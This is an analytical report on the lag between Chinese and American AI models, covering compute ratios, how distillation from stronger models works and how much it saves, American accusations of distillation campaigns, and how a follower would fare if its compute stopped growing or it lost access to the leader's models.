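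The gap seems to have widened since July, though it is hard to be sure. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months. In a December commentary, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?"), the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) pointed out that no Chinese model was in the top ten on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. But Artificial Analysis had made its tests harder in late October, and the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old ones, so the new tests may have exposed a gap that was already there.

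### The gap in computing

The gap in computing is much larger than a few months' lag might suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The ratio between the United States and China is smaller, about five to one, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security.

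Estimates for single training runs show how the gap has moved since 2024. They are rough, because developers rarely publish these figures.

| American model | Chinese model | American training compute divided by Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 10 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 16 |

Chinese training runs have grown quickly too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably took nearly six times as much computing as K2 Thinking had eight months earlier, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026). This estimate assumes that Moonshot used as much training text as another Chinese developer did.

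Epoch AI tentatively concludes that the overall ratio has not changed much, and thinks this is why the lag between the models has stayed fairly steady. It doubts the lag will narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centers with millions of chips while Chinese companies face export controls and weaker domestic production. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has also said the gap between the two countries may actually be widening.

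### Inventing and copying methods

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer could compete with a tenth of its rival's computing power: inventing better methods faster, copying the rival's methods, and using the rival's models to train its own. Each closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one.

A shortage of chips pushes developers to be inventive. A small developer may also take more risks, because it loses less when a training run fails. DeepSeek, for example, found ways to handle long texts and do reinforcement learning with less computing. But laboratories use most of their computing for experiments, and larger developers can run more of them. They can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed the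 Transformer-based language model and the reasoning model, so Epoch AI sees little reason to expect smaller developers to invent faster.

Copying an advance is easier than making it first. After Google DeepMind announced its protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a rival within seven months from the few details then public. The rival model scored 80 on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and used perhaps half the computing. Several laboratories also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

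A developer that copies others still has to work out which details matter and then train a model, which might take another three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has evidently not replaced their own research. The larger developers can also copy smaller ones, especially Chinese companies that publish their weights and methods. Epoch AI doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold gap.

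### How distillation works

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, helps the side with fewer chips more, because a weaker model gains more from a stronger model's outputs than the stronger model gains from the weaker one's.

1. It writes many prompts in an area where it wants to improve, such as finding faults in software.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them where it can get it.
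3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the saved answers one token at a time, adjusting the weights as in ordinary training.

Distillation saves computing because the student model learns from another model's worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. In reinforcement learning, it would need about 10,000 attempts for each success it could learn from. If distillation first raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs only about ten.

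CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes other ways to use a teacher model. A developer can have it remove errors and duplicates from existing training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is most valuable where answers are hard to check. For example, it takes a very capable model to judge whether a program rewritten in another language still has all its features.

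DeepSeek's own work gives some idea of how much a student model can learn from its teacher. The company trained several of Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 answers, or some 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares their scores with those of the teacher, R1, on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA). The model sizes include only the weights used for each token.

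| Model | Size in weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model scored 86 percent as high as R1 on MATH, but less than half as high on the science questions in GPQA. The apparent saving in pretraining compute therefore depends on the test, from several-fold on GPQA to a factor of hundreds or more on MATH.

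Broader sets of tests suggest a smaller saving from distillation. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. Distilled models may also do worse outside the areas they trained on than their scores suggest. Even with distillation, a developer still needs its own reinforcement learning to build a good reasoning model.

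Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it. A threefold saving, for example, would reduce the gap to a little over threefold.

The lag between Chinese and American models suggests a similar or slightly smaller effect. Whitfill and colleagues' results imply that a developer using the same methods with a tenth of the computing would be 10 to 11 months behind. Chinese models have usually been seven or eight months behind, which suggests that all of their developers' ways of catching up, taken together, are equivalent to about twice as much computing. This estimate is rough because the tenfold ratio does not hold for every company.

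### The American accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the traffic with ordinary requests. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

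CNAS cites an estimate that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of training where R1 learned to imitate good answers. If the three companies had divided the Claude tokens equally, each would have had roughly 8 to 21 times that amount.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They recommend that American developers watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they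 find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. By Epoch AI's release dates, several of them came out after that period, including GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The original R1 came out in January 2025, so it could not have been trained on models released later, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, and American models from that year may have contributed to those updates.

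The agencies also accuse Moonshot AI of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 appeared, so the data probably affected just the last stages of K3's training. (Those stages can matter a lot, especially for agents.)

The scale of the extraction is good evidence that the companies found it useful, but it does not show how much of their models' ability came from it. CNAS acknowledges that measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It relies instead on indirect evidence: firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to this trouble without some benefit, and China has relatively few suppliers of the expert-made training data that American developers buy. A researcher at Fudan University has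 also said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts.

Anthropic itself attributed the distillation to these companies, and Qi notes that they have not publicly confirmed all of its account. Qi concludes that outsiders cannot tell how much distillation contributed to any one company's models.

### Work that distillation does not explain

Chan told Congress that distillation campaigns are serious but do not fully explain Chinese progress. DeepSeek designed a "sparse" attention mechanism that cuts the computing and memory a model needs for long texts, and Z.ai later adopted it. Moonshot AI developed a different design that handles up to a million tokens with far fewer computing resources. A developer could not learn such designs from Claude's answers, because the answers do not show how a model's calculations are organized. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published their designs,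 and American researchers recognize them as real innovations.

These methods matter for running models as well as training them. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven tests. Much smaller models have also become surprisingly good. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion weights, scored within a point of a 1.7-trillion-weight DeepSeek model on the Artificial Analysis index then in use. At one byte per weight, Qwen 3.8 fits on a single AI chip.

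Chinese developers have also started to train large models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion weights for each token, and a common rule puts training compute at six calculations per active weight per token:

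6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which suggests they were something like Huawei's older Ascend 910B. At the efficiency Huawei has reported for a smaller cluster, training LongCat would take about 33 days, so Meituan's claim is plausible. However, LongCat is well behind the best models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

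Chinese chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's in running models than in training them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one of Nvidia's GB300s does the work of three to five Huawei Ascends in inference but eight to ten in frontier training. A training run on the scale of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's new 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires, because the developer has to test designs and data first.

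### Applying the record to a freeze

China's stock of computing power kept growing throughout this period, so its developers' record shows how well a developer can follow the leaders with a small but growing stock. If China's stock had stopped growing while America's grew 2.6-fold a year, a tenfold gap would have become 26-fold after one year and 68-fold after two. By the earlier rule of thumb, each year would have added more than four months to China's lag. A halt in Taiwan's production would have a different effect, because it would stop most American growth while Huawei kept producing chips.

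Distillation also works only while the leader's models are running and the follower can reach them. If China destroyed the American data centers that serve Claude and GPT, it would lose the best models it can distill from. The United States could also cut China off without a strike by closing its models to outsiders, and it has begun to move in that direction. Anthropic gave only selected customers access to Mythos Preview, and American developers now hide much of their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Qi thinks these restrictions may be one reason the gap has started to widen.

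Developers would keep any outputs they had already saved from American models. About 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, can hold 100 billion tokens of text, and developers can train on that text repeatedly. But it would include nothing from later American models.

A follower could also run its own teacher model. Open-weight models would remain available, and Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months. But most of the leading ones are already Chinese, so China would gain little from distilling them. Stolen weights would be more useful, because the thief could keep distilling from them after the owner's data centers were gone. Running the teacher would not take many chips. At the slower of the two speeds that SemiAnalysis measured, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips would generate 100 billion tokens in a little over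 eight days, and a model ten times slower would take about twelve weeks.

A country that lost most of its chips could also distill its best model into smaller ones for routine work, as long as it had kept a copy of that model. It could run many more copies of the smaller models on the chips that survived. If a smaller model did a particular job equally well with a tenth of the computing for each answer, it would make up for a 90 percent loss of chips on that job. The country would still need the large model for the hardest tasks.

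It is less clear whether such a country could improve its models as fast as its rivals. Chinese developers have stayed an average of seven months behind the frontier, partly because they could read American research, hire people who knew the methods and query American models. If the United States had only a tenth of its chips, it would start with better models and more experienced researchers than China had, but it could count on the same help only if whoever moved ahead left their work open. Chinese developers publish many of their weights and methods today, but they might stop in a war.

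Following the leading developers may become harder in any case. Qi cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mainly because AI now does much of the company's research. If Anthropic kept up that pace and a follower's pace did not change, the time the follower needs to reach the level of Anthropic's latest models would grow by almost eleven months each year, starting from seven months today.
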